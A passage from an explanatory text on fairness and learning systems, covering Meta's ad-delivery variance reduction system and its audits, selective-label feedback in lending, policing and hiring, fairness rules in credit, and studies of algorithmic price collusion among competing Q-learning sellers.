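The system compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms. The actual audience is those who saw the advertisement in question. For each group g, such as women or men, Meta calculates its share of the views in both audiences, and then

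variance = ½ Σ |eligible share of g − actual share of g|

The variance is the smallest fraction of views that would have to move between groups for the actual audience to match the eligible one. If half of the shop's eligible audience are women, the variance is 50 per cent under the cheapest plan and zero under equal exposure. Spending the same budget on each sex makes women 40 per cent of the actual audience, so the variance is 10 per cent.

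The eligible audience is weighted by how many advertisements each person saw in the last 30 days. This baseline includes any existing imbalance among the platform's users and in the advertiser's choice of area. An advertisement for a flat shown only in a mostly white suburb could have zero variance and still reach almost no Black families.

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta's engineers built the controller. Its state has two parts. One is a numerical summary of the user, which a separate model learns from what people click on. The other records which groups the advertisement has reached too little or too much so far, but not by how much. In one version the controller either raises the advertisement's bid or leaves it unchanged, and in a second version it either raises or lowers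 the bid. Fixed multipliers determine the size of the change, and the upward one is large enough to put the advertisement first in about 40 per cent of auctions.

The controller receives its reward after a batch of views. Each view by a member of an under-served group adds one, and each view by a member of an over-served group subtracts one. If women are under-served and men over-served, and the next ten views go to seven women and three men, the reward is 4 plus random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy. Because the controller gets no result for individual views, a neural network learns to divide the total among them.

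Timmaraju and colleagues note that a bid doesn't affect which user comes next, so the task resembles a contextual bandit. They trained the controller on simulated auctions with randomly chosen actions and kept its policy fixed once it was in use. One controller handles sex and another handles estimated race. If they disagree, the first version leaves the bid unchanged and the second lowers it.

In a two-week live test, the version that could also lower bids cut the number of housing advertisements with a variance above 10 per cent by 76 per cent for sex and 54 per cent for race. The version that could only raise bids cut it by 54 and 30 per cent. Both did better in simulation, where the stronger version reached 92 and 68 per cent. The company ran this test on its own system, but the results are fairly credible because the effect was large and the company reported that the live results were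 weaker than the simulated ones.

### Why deleting sex and race doesn't help

Ali and colleagues found their skews with neutral targeting, so stopping advertisers from targeting by protected attributes doesn't address the cause. Such limits are a natural response to discrimination, and Meta already applies them to campaigns for housing, jobs and financial products. According to Meta's *Ads and Commerce*, these campaigns switch to all genders, and advertisers generally have to include everyone from 18 to 65 and over.

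Deleting the attribute from the learning system wouldn't remove the skew either. Suppose the shop's system knows only which of two websites a person is reading. Women make up 80 per cent of the first site's readers and 20 per cent of the second's, so an average view costs €1.40 on the first and €1.10 on the second. The system spends everything on the second site only because it is cheaper, but it is cheaper because fewer of its readers are women. The ad therefore reaches about 55 women and 218 men.

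Meta's engineers excluded sex and race, and anything derived from them, from the user summaries, but the controller could still raise the right bids to shift the advertisement towards women. If the summaries had held no information about sex, it could only have made the advertisement more or less common overall. This is good evidence that the remaining data reveal a great deal about users' sex. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* observes that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the attributes directly.

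Detecting a skew in who sees an advertisement also requires data on sex and race. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postal areas, using both only in aggregate. If it deleted this data, it could not measure the skew, and the advertisements would still go mostly to the people who were cheapest to reach.

### The compliance figures

The settlement set targets for the share of housing advertisements that had to stay below each level of variance. Every four months a consultancy, Guidehouse, checked Meta's figures. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) covers May to August 2024 and gives these results for advertisements with at least 300 views:

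| Variance limit | Target share of advertisements | Share Meta achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent, by sex | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| 5 per cent, by sex | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| 10 per cent, by estimated race | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| 5 per cent, by estimated race | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, including the slightly stricter ones for advertisements with more than 1,000 views. Even so, about one in six housing advertisements exceeded the 10 per cent limit for race.

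Guidehouse recalculated the shares from totals that Meta supplied and found no difference from Meta's figures, which confirms only Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse had no records of individual views and built artificial data to test the method. The test results depended on the probability the software required before it assigned someone to a racial group, though Guidehouse considered Meta's 50 per cent threshold reasonable. Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid for the review, with the Justice Department's consent.

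### An outside audit and its criticisms

Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran each advertisement twice and declared only one copy to be for housing, which switched the system on for that copy. To avoid breaking the rules, they advertised things other than housing, such as a hair product, golf, university courses and insurance. Each copy ran for 24 hours with a $20 budget and an audience drawn from North Carolina's voter records, balanced by race and sex.

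Imana and colleagues ran 36 such pairs, half to measure race and half to measure sex. Without the system, the variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10 per cent in every pair and below 5 per cent in 15. The effect on sex was smaller because 15 of the 18 pairs were already below 5 per cent without the system. The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they used the average audience of the copies that the system had adjusted. This choice favours the system, since those copies tend to lie near their own average, but it is unlikely to explain the whole drop because the unadjusted copies were so far from that average.

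The adjusted copies reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and reaching a thousand people cost 12 per cent more. In the shop's example, equal exposure takes views from men but gives 120 to women. But in four of the six comparisons for the hair product, which Facebook tended to show to Black women, both groups saw the advertisement less. Philosophers call it levelling down when groups become more equal but nobody is better off.

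Imana and colleagues also show how a company could meet the targets without achieving their purpose, which would be a kind of reward hacking. The variance counts views rather than people, so if half the eligible audience are women, it is zero when a hundred men each see a job once and one woman sees it a hundred times. The targets also count advertisements of every size equally. In a sample of 32,867 political advertisements, the largest 19 per cent accounted for 79 per cent of all views, so a company allowed to miss its target on 19 per cent of advertisements could leave most views unprotected. Imana and colleagues don't claim that Meta exploited these weaknesses in the terms.

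Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, without published targets, and it seems to have done much less there. When Imana and colleagues declared the hair product advertisement as housing, 43 to 44 per cent of its views went to Black users. When they declared it as a job or credit advertisement, the share was 55 to 60 per cent, close to the 60 to 65 per cent with no declaration. These figures come from one product and three audiences, but they suggest that the binding targets mattered more than the software.

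Imana and colleagues tested a simpler method, which divided $20 equally among four campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, each group got more exposure than under Meta's system, and the cost per person was lower. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, as the shop's second plan shows, but anyone can understand and check them. But the shop couldn't target women and men in separate campaigns, because under its rules Meta resets the targeting of a declared job advertisement to all genders, so the platform would have to divide the budget itself.

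### After the settlement

The court's oversight ran until 27 June 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Under the agreement, Meta's duties to run the system, meet the targets and pay a reviewer ended when the oversight did. Some restrictions on advertisers outlasted the agreement. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), from a service that tracks company policies, shows that on 9 July Meta still required advertisers to declare housing, job and financial advertisements. This requirement applies to advertisers, so it is not evidence that Meta still adjusts bids or keeps to the old limits.

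Outsiders could repeat the paired test, without Meta's permission, to check whether the company has switched the system off or weakened it. The original test used 72 advertisements with a total budget of $1,440. If declared and undeclared copies now reach the same audience, Meta has probably done one or the other.

### What the law covers

Under the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act applies this doctrine to employment. An employer has to show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, a claimant can win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. For housing, the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims,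 but required claimants to show that a specific policy caused the disparity.

Federal enforcement has weakened since then. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact provisions from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Neither step can repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court, so private claims under the two Acts don't depend on the government's priorities.

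It is less clear how these laws apply to a delivery algorithm. The shop could say it chose a neutral audience. The platform could say it merely carried someone else's advertisement, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for other people's content. Ali and colleagues suggest their findings may weaken this defence, because the platform decides who sees the advertisement. If a court considered whether the exclusion was justified, the shop would have to defend excluding every woman for the sake of 1.2 clicks, when dividing the budget equally would have meant one fewer click.

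Under European Union law, a neutral practice that puts a group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Directive 2006/54 applies this rule to sex discrimination at work, and Directive 2000/43 applies it to racial discrimination in work, housing and services. Saving money on advertising is probably a legitimate aim, so a case would depend on whether the skew in ad delivery was necessary. Directive 2004/113, on sex discrimination in goods and services, excludes the content of advertising, but whether it covers delivery is open to dispute.

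Two newer EU laws approach the problem differently. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms from targeting advertisements by profiling people using sensitive data, which includes race but not sex. A system that responds only to prices might not count as profiling under this rule. The AI Act classifies systems that place targeted job advertisements as high-risk, and the EU is phasing in the duties that apply to them.

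In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users. The Institute's rulings aren't binding. The complaint came from campaigners who had run test advertisements. A woman who never sees a job advertisement has no reason to suspect that men saw it, so individual complaints will rarely reveal such cases.

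## Discrimination from learning only about the people chosen

A lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer finds out how people perform only if it hires them. This is called one-sided feedback, or the selective labels problem. The job advertisement missed women because they cost more to reach, but one-sided feedback can exclude a group even when serving it would be profitable, because the system has a mistaken estimate of the group and stops collecting the data that would correct it.

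### Ten unlucky loans

Suppose a lender earns €100 on each loan that a customer repays and loses €400 on each default. It breaks even when 80 per cent of borrowers repay. Members of a group it has never served would repay 85 per cent of the time. The lender makes ten loans to the group and stops for good if fewer than eight borrowers repay. The chances of passing this test are:

- all ten repay: 0.85¹⁰ = 0.197
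- nine repay: 10 × 0.85⁹ × 0.15 = 0.347
- eight repay: 45 × 0.85⁸ × 0.15² = 0.276

These probabilities add up to 0.82, so the lender excludes a creditworthy group about 18 per cent of the time. It then makes no more loans to that group, so it gets no data that could correct the mistake. A trial of 100 loans with the same 80 per cent cut-off would reduce the risk of this mistake to about 7 per cent.

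The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the group would repay only 75 per cent of the time, the lender has a 53 per cent chance of seeing at least eight repayments and carrying on. But each new loan adds to its records, so it eventually notices the losses. Errors in a group's favour therefore tend to disappear while errors against it remain, even if the lender has no prejudice. New and small groups are most at risk, since three bad loans hardly matter when a lender has thousands of records on a group.

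Stopping could be a mistake even given what the lender knew. Suppose seven of the ten borrowers repaid, and the lender had thought beforehand that repayment rates of 85 and 75 per cent were equally likely. It should now give the higher rate a probability of 34 per cent, so it expects to lose about €8 on the next loan. A lender that considers only that loan will stop. But 100 more loans would cost about €800 on average and would usually show which rate is right. If the group turned out to be creditworthy, the next 1,000 loans would earn €25,000. A one-in-three chance of that gain justifies the cost of the experiment, although each lender would prefer a rival to pay for it.

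Lenders can also use credit bureau records to see how applicants they rejected repaid loans from other lenders. These records don't help when the other lenders rejected those applicants too.

These problems can arise without an RL algorithm. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) extends the same concerns to retrained predictive models.

### Patrols and records

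Police forces have used software to predict where crime will occur and to choose where officers patrol. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this with an urn of coloured balls and a city with one officer and two districts:

1. The urn starts with a red ball for each recorded crime in district A and a black ball for each one in district B.
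2. Each day the police draw a ball at random, and its colour determines where the officer goes.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. If not, only the original ball goes back.
4. The district without a patrol adds nothing to the urn, whatever happens there.

Suppose the officer is equally likely to find a crime in either district, and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. The share of red balls eventually settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. There is therefore a 50 per cent chance that one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols, even though the districts are identical.

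With more initial records, the outcome depends less on luck and more on those records. The two districts of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. Even if crime in the two were equal, the first would keep getting about 62 per cent of the patrols.

If the crime rates differ at all, the model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues give the example of 10 and 11 per cent. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the shift can take a very long time. Starting from one ball of each colour and ignoring luck, the 11 per cent district would need about 31 billion recorded crimes before it received nine in ten patrols. At rates this close, initial records and early luck matter far more than the difference in rates.

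The drift is faster when the gap is larger or the software discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts, using estimates of actual drug use and giving each ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first district, which had only 56.7 per cent of the two districts' drug crime.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first district about 60 per cent of patrols, only three percentage points too high. Reports therefore weaken the loop in this model but don't remove it. The calculation assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere, but Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

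Their correction discards some of the records. When an officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball from the urn and add a ball for the crime only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. Suppose district A gets 90 of every 100 patrols, and officers find a crime on one visit in ten in both districts. They then find nine crimes in A and one in B. On average, the rule keeps a tenth of A's records and nine tenths of B's, which leaves 0.9 from each district. In the long run, the mix of colours in the urn matches the true crime rates.

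Ensign and colleagues also applied this filter to the data going into a simulated version of PredPol, a commercial program, without changing the program. Over 300 simulated years, the unfiltered predictions varied widely from run to run, and the program seemed prone to runaway feedback even when the data included many reports from residents. The filtered predictions were noisy but stayed around the correct ratio. The filter can't help with a district that officers never visit, because there are no records to keep.

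### Did real police software do this?

The evidence for a runaway loop comes from mathematics and simulation. PredPol's developers objected that their software relied on crimes reported by victims, such as burglary and car theft, not drug arrests. If so, the loop would be weaker, because crimes that officers discovered themselves would add little to the data.

In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler published a randomised trial from Los Angeles. Brantingham and Mohler had co-founded PredPol. Software chose the patrol areas on some days and human analysts chose them on others, and the racial mix of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. The trial compared the software with existing practice, so it can't show that either was fair. A feedback loop that built up over months would also have affected both kinds of day, because the analysts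 and the software used the same crime records.

In 2021, journalists at The Markup and Gizmodo analysed 5.9 million PredPol predictions and found that the software disproportionately targeted neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and poorer residents. This is good evidence of unequal policing, but not of a feedback loop, because differences in reported crime could produce the same pattern. To find a feedback loop, researchers would need to know which records came from patrols and how the predictions changed as those records accumulated.

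### Optimism as a hiring method

A system can avoid giving up too early if it treats uncertainty as a reason to try something. The upper-confidence-bound rule does this by scoring each option on the best result that the data make plausible. For the lender, a simple version is:

score = p + 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of loans repaid so far and n is the number of loans. After seven repayments out of ten, the score is 0.98, above the 0.80 the lender needs, so it keeps lending. After 70 out of 100, the score is 0.79, so the lender stops. After ten loans, the lender would stop only if four or fewer had been repaid, which would happen to the creditworthy group about 0.14 per cent of the time instead of 18 per cent.

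Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied this idea to job applications at a large American company. The company was hiring for consulting, financial analysis and data science, and its recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants on their CVs alone. The exploring algorithm gave each applicant the score

s(x) = Ê(x) + αB(x), where B(x) = √((x − x̄)′V⁻¹(x − x̄))

The vector x describes the applicant's education, experience and other details, and Ê(x) is the estimated chance that the company would hire the person after an interview. B(x) is a bonus for being unusual. It grows as x moves away from the average applicant x̄, especially in details that vary little in the training data. V measures this variation. The weight α was 1.96. The bonuses shrink as the algorithm learns about more kinds of applicant.

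Li and colleagues trained this algorithm and an ordinary supervised one on interviews from 2016 and 2017. They then let both choose among 39,947 applications from January 2018 to April 2019, updating the algorithms after every 100 applicants. Both had to select as many people as the recruiters had.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
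| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up about 13 per cent of the applicants. Both algorithms chose candidates whom the company was far more likely to hire, but the supervised algorithm more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic, while the exploring algorithm more than doubled it without any diversity target. When Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring algorithm's inputs, it still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had.

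The study was not a live trial, and it has a selective labels problem of its own. If the algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed only five of them, the algorithm could learn from only those five. To estimate how the others would have done, Li and colleagues gave more weight to similar people the company had interviewed. This works if recruiters couldn't spot talent that the data didn't show. That assumption has decent support, because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the people chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones.

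A more basic limitation is that "hired" means the company's managers liked the candidate and the candidate accepted. If the managers are biased, the algorithms learn to select the candidates those managers favor. The company had performance ratings for only a few of the people it hired, and these give weak evidence that the people the algorithms rated higher also did better work.

Employers don't seem to use such methods. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which 41 per cent of American firms used algorithms to predict how well people would fit a job. They believe that most commercial products use supervised learning, and they found no report of a firm using a bandit. If many employers rent the same screening program, a mistaken estimate can exclude someone from all of them, and then no employer has the data to correct it. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed applicants aged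 40 and over to bring a collective claim that screening tools from the software company Workday had disadvantaged them. The judge did not decide whether the tools discriminate.

### Who pays for the experiment?

The exploring algorithm's choices had an estimated hiring rate five percentage points below the supervised algorithm's, which was part of what the company gave up in order to learn. The number of interviews was fixed, so some applicants also lost out. The Asian share of interviews fell from 57 per cent under the recruiters to 43 per cent under the exploring algorithm. Applicants who lose an interview this way don't benefit from what the company learns.

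Exploration in hiring, though, is mostly good for the people chosen, because they get an interview they would otherwise have missed. Lending is more dangerous for them. The lender's 100 extra loans cost it about €800 on average, but 15 to 25 of the borrowers would probably default and be left with debts and worse credit records. In policing, exploration means sending officers to a district because the force knows little about it, and the residents may not want the attention. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) mentions a still harsher case, in which a court decides bail by tossing a coin.

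In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), Manish Raghavan and three co-authors treat exploration as a burden that future users impose on current ones. They also prove that when one algorithm learns from both a majority and a minority, the majority's presence can make the minority's results worse, even though it adds data, and that in a certain sense no algorithm can always avoid this.

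They also show that if people differ enough from each other, an algorithm that always picks the option that currently looks best can learn nearly as well as one that explores on purpose, because the variety of cases provides the information that exploring would. This doesn't help the group that the lender dropped after ten loans, because the lender rejects every member and so learns nothing from how much they vary.

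A lender could at least shift the cost of exploration from borrowers to itself. It could start with small loans, limit what a borrower owes after a default, and keep experimental loans off credit records. The €800 would rise, but the lender is also the one that stands to earn the €25,000.

### When a fairness rule harms the group it protects

A regulator could require a lender to approve the same share of applicants from every group instead of waiting for it to explore. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can lower the protected group's credit scores. In its model, repayment raises a borrower's score, default lowers it, and rejection leaves it unchanged on average.

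Suppose the protected group has 100 applicants. Twenty of them have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 have a 70 per cent chance and 50 have a 50 per cent chance. Repaying adds 50 points to a borrower's score and defaulting takes away 100. The lender's gains and losses are the same as before. It knows each applicant's chance of repaying, so it lends to the safest applicants first.

| Loans to the group | Lender's profit | Average change in the group's scores |
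|---|---|---|
| 20 | €1,000 | +7.0 |
| 50 | −€500 | +8.5 |
| 60 | −€2,000 | +6.0 |
| 90 | −€6,500 | −1.5 |

A lender that only wants profit makes 20 loans to the protected group. The group would do better with 50, so some pressure to lend more would help. But if the other group is much larger and 90 per cent of its members are good risks, a rule of equal approval rates leads to 90 loans to the protected group. The lender accepts a €6,500 loss on these loans to avoid turning away thousands of good customers in the other group. The protected group's average score then falls, which would not have happened without the rule.

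Liu and colleagues prove that profit-seeking never lowers the group's average score if lenders need a higher chance of repayment to benefit from a loan than borrowers do. In this example, the lender needs an 80 per cent chance, while the borrower's score rises on average at anything above 67 per cent. Liu and colleagues also examine a rule that equalises approval rates only among people who would repay. It too can cause harm by encouraging too many loans. It can also lead to fewer loans than profit-seeking would, and neither rule is better in every case.

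Their argument is weaker when the lender underestimates the group. Liu and colleagues show that such a lender makes too few loans, so a fairness rule helps in more cases. The lender that stopped after ten unlucky loans is an extreme example. An equal-approval rule would have forced it to keep lending, and it would have learned from the new loans that it was wrong about the group. Whether to impose such a rule therefore depends partly on why the lender makes so few loans to the group.

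They suggest aiming more directly to raise the group's scores as much as possible while limiting the lender's loss of profit. In the table, this means stopping at 50 loans, at a cost of €1,500. The method needs a good forecast of how loans affect borrowers, and a lender that has never served the group has little to base one on. The model also covers only one round of lending.

Valdrighi and colleagues study when a fairer policy also benefits the lender in the long run. An applicant with an 80 per cent chance of repaying brings the lender no profit today, but in the example their score rises by 20 points on average, so they may be a better customer next time. If accepting disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point makes them less costly to the lender later than rejecting them would, a lender that gives fairness too little weight does worse on both profit and fairness. This holds for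 rules that help the worst-off group without reducing anyone's approvals. If the rule also cuts approvals in the other group, the lender's gains have to outweigh its losses there.

The result depends on how the lender measures success. Valdrighi and colleagues find that a lender scored on accuracy can score higher because people have become less creditworthy. For example, if applicants who had an even chance of repaying fall into difficulty and become almost certain to default, the lender can predict their outcomes more accurately.

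### Fairness rules for systems that are still learning

These results mostly concern fixed policies. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), by Shahin Jabbari and four co-authors, studies a system that has to be fair while it learns. Under the paper's rule, the system must never favour one action over another that has a higher long-term reward. The best possible policy satisfies this rule, so a system with complete information could be fair without giving up any reward.

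A learning system has to treat actions equally until it has evidence that one is better. Suppose the best outcome lies at the end of 20 steps, with one right choice out of two at each step. A system that chooses at random gets there about once in a million attempts, or about once in a trillion with 40 steps. Jabbari and his co-authors prove that learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states in this way. They also present an algorithm whose learning time grows far more slowly, but it may break the rule slightly. Their rule measures merit by the reward, so it offers no protection when the reward itself is unfair, as when a hospital program used cost to represent illness.

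Other researchers write fairness between groups into the system's constraints or objective. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) reviews several such methods, including one whose developers found that long-term fairness may require giving up short-term gains. One-sided feedback makes a fairness constraint hard to check. Suppose a lender must approve equal shares of the people in each group who would repay. Its records don't show how many rejected applicants would have repaid, so it can look fair in those records when it isn't.

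*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses this with a learning method designed to control the gap between observed and true unfairness. In a simulated lending market with ten credit scores, the method matched the fairness of a system that had access to every applicant's true outcome, and it earned a higher reward. However, the method needed careful tuning, and the simulated market was far simpler than a real one.

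Much of the recent evidence on long-term fairness in lending comes from simulations. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) explains that to measure long-term harm to a protected group, a real lender would have to apply rules it expects to fail, which would be unethical and conflict with fair-lending regulations. In the paper's simulation, people decide whether to apply after seeing how the lender has treated their group, a factor most models leave out. If rejections discourage them from applying, the lender gets no data about them.

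## Prices and trades set by competing learners

If two competing shops let learning systems set their prices, each system learns from a market that the other keeps changing. Economists worry that both shops could end up charging cartel prices, even though each system is rewarded only for its own shop's profit and neither can contact the other.

### Q-learning with a rival

The standard experiment uses Q-learning, the method that moved the imaginary shop's estimate for a 20 per cent offer from 12 to 12.07. As a formula, each update is:

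new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is any action available in that state. The learning rate α, 0.1 in the shop's example, sets how far the estimate moves towards the target in square brackets.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues put two such learners in a simulated market. Each seller chose among 15 prices, and the state was the pair of prices from the previous period. Each seller therefore had to learn 3,375 estimates, one for each of the 15 prices in each of the 225 states. Both sellers chose prices at random at first, then did so less and less often. In the main setting, about 67 per cent of choices were still random after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million.

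To put the model in euros, suppose each unit costs a seller €1 and there are 1,000 potential customers per period. At the competitive price of €1.47, each seller earns €223, and neither could earn more that period by changing its price alone. At the monopoly price of about €1.93, which maximises their joint profit, each earns €337. Prices normally stay below that level because a seller can earn more by undercutting its rival. If one cuts its price to €1.66 while the other stays at €1.93, the first earns about €412 and the other €200.

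Calvano and colleagues measure the outcome with a profit-gain index:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The index is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. It averaged 0.85 in the main experiment, which in the example means each seller earns about €320.

| Simulated market | Average profit gain (Δ) |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 0.85 |
| Three sellers | 0.64 |
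| Four sellers | 0.56 |
| Two sellers, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 0.71 |
| Two sellers, with large random swings in demand | 0.70 |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |

The result held across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, with the index for two identical sellers staying between 0.70 and 0.90. The index fell to 0.16 when the sellers gave little weight to future profits (γ = 0.35), and it was also low when they had no memory of past prices. A seller without memory can't respond to being undercut, so the high prices seemed to depend on such responses.

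To look for the responses directly, Calvano and colleagues waited until the sellers had settled, then forced one to undercut the other for a single period. Both then carried on with what they had learned. In the next period, the other seller cut its price from 1.78 by about 13 per cent. Prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the undercutting seller made less profit than if it had left its price alone.

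Economists call this pattern a reward-punishment scheme, and many think it distinguishes collusion from prices that are merely high. It can deter undercutting because price wars are expensive. In the euro example, a seller gains €75 by undercutting once but loses €114 in a single later period at the competitive price. "Punishment" here refers only to the sequence of prices, not to the sellers' motives.

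### Eight years of practice

With middling settings, a pair of sellers needed 850,000 periods on average for their learning to settle, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow but point out that profits began to rise much earlier and that firms could train their systems in a simulator first. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) also considers learning at live prices likely infeasible.

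Training in a simulator poses a problem because the rival there differs from the one in the real market. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained seller with one it had not trained with, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs learned to raise prices again in less than a tenth of the original time.

*Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, argues that the experiment assumes too much cooperation at the outset. The competitors all commit to the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same time. They keep using the algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule would do better. To arrange all this, firms would probably already need an explicit cartel agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that Q-learning is particularly widespread in real pricing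 software.

In Timo Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, the sellers took turns setting prices instead of moving at the same time, and they still learned collusive prices when the list of possible prices was short. With longer lists, prices increasingly moved in cycles above the competitive level.

### Punishment or poor exploration?

A more fundamental criticism is that the high prices may not come from genuine collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) relays a distinction between genuine collusion, in which a reward-punishment scheme sustains high prices, and spurious collusion, in which the algorithms fail to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Abada and Lambin (2023) attributed results of this kind to imperfect exploration. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reports that other researchers found no collusion among Q-learning sellers that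 explored enough. But Calvano and colleagues got their highest profit gains when sellers explored extensively before they stopped, so too little exploration can't be the whole explanation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, and a forced one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, much as before. They then switched learning off and examined what each seller would do in every situation:

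- When they forced one seller to raise its price, the other responded with a price cut in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, just as it did after an undercut.
- They matched each seller with a scripted rival that charged a high price until someone undercut it and charged the competitive price for ever after. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the learned sellers undercut this rival and so lost the high prices for good.
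- In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 states led back to the same long-run prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance at all.
- They calculated the best possible plan against each seller's actual partner. It would have raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average, or by 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained more exactly as in the original study.

The response to a price rise isn't conclusive, because a rule for protecting a price could punish any departure from it. Calvano and colleagues also noticed that prices nearly always returned from every state, and took this as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. They noted that after a small cut both sellers often cut further, which would not obviously happen if prices were just settling back. But prices set by a table of 225 entries can jump almost anywhere before they return, so the further cuts don't prove that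 the sellers are punishing the first one.

The profitable plan is harder to reconcile with a working deterrent, which should make even the best deviation unprofitable. This deterrent prevents only a single naive price cut. High prices could still last a long time, because finding the best plan requires complete knowledge of the partner's table, which no real seller has. Like the lender that stopped after ten unlucky loans, sellers that have stopped experimenting never discover a better choice. Customers pay the same high price whether a threat or a lack of experimentation sustains it, but the difference matters to a regulator who plans to prove a threat in court.

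### High prices without any threat

Even if the learned threats are doubtful, the prices aren't necessarily mistakes that better software would correct, as *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) brought the result to a wider audience.

In the theorem, one seller moves first and commits to a "no-regret" algorithm, which learns from past prices until, on average, it earns about as much as the best single fixed price would have earned in hindsight. This is a reasonable way to compete, and it includes no plan to punish anyone. A second seller then chooses its pricing to make money in the resulting market.

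Prices can rise when a pricing algorithm learns to respond to a rival that varies its prices at random. Suppose two shops sell a product that costs them nothing, prices are whole euros up to €10, and each customer buys from the cheaper shop. Ordinary competition would push the price down to €1. But suppose the second shop tosses a coin for each customer and charges either €4 or €10. The first shop can charge €3 and always sell, earning €3 per customer, or charge €9 and sell half the time, earning €4.50 per customer on average. No other price earns more than €9 does, so its algorithm learns to charge €9. Customers then pay €4 half the time and €9 the other half, or €6.50 on average.

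The second shop sets its prices by coin flip, regardless of what the first shop does, so its prices can't serve as a threat. The second shop earns €2 per customer, far more than under ordinary competition. It could earn more for a while by charging €8 every time, but the first shop's algorithm would learn to undercut that, and the price would start to fall. Occasional very high prices keep the first shop's algorithm from competing hard.

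Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that the second seller doesn't need to be this sophisticated. If it earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random, both sellers get a fixed share of the monopoly revenue. The share they can prove is small, but their numerical evidence suggests the true share is at least 74 per cent. For a stricter class of first-mover algorithms, they also find pairs of strategies that neither seller would want to change, so these high prices don't result from a failure to optimise.

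The model has only two sellers, its customers always buy something, and one seller must commit to its algorithm before the other chooses. In the simplest version of the market, prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms. The danger therefore comes from how the two algorithms combine, so a regulator who inspected each one separately might approve both.

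### German petrol stations

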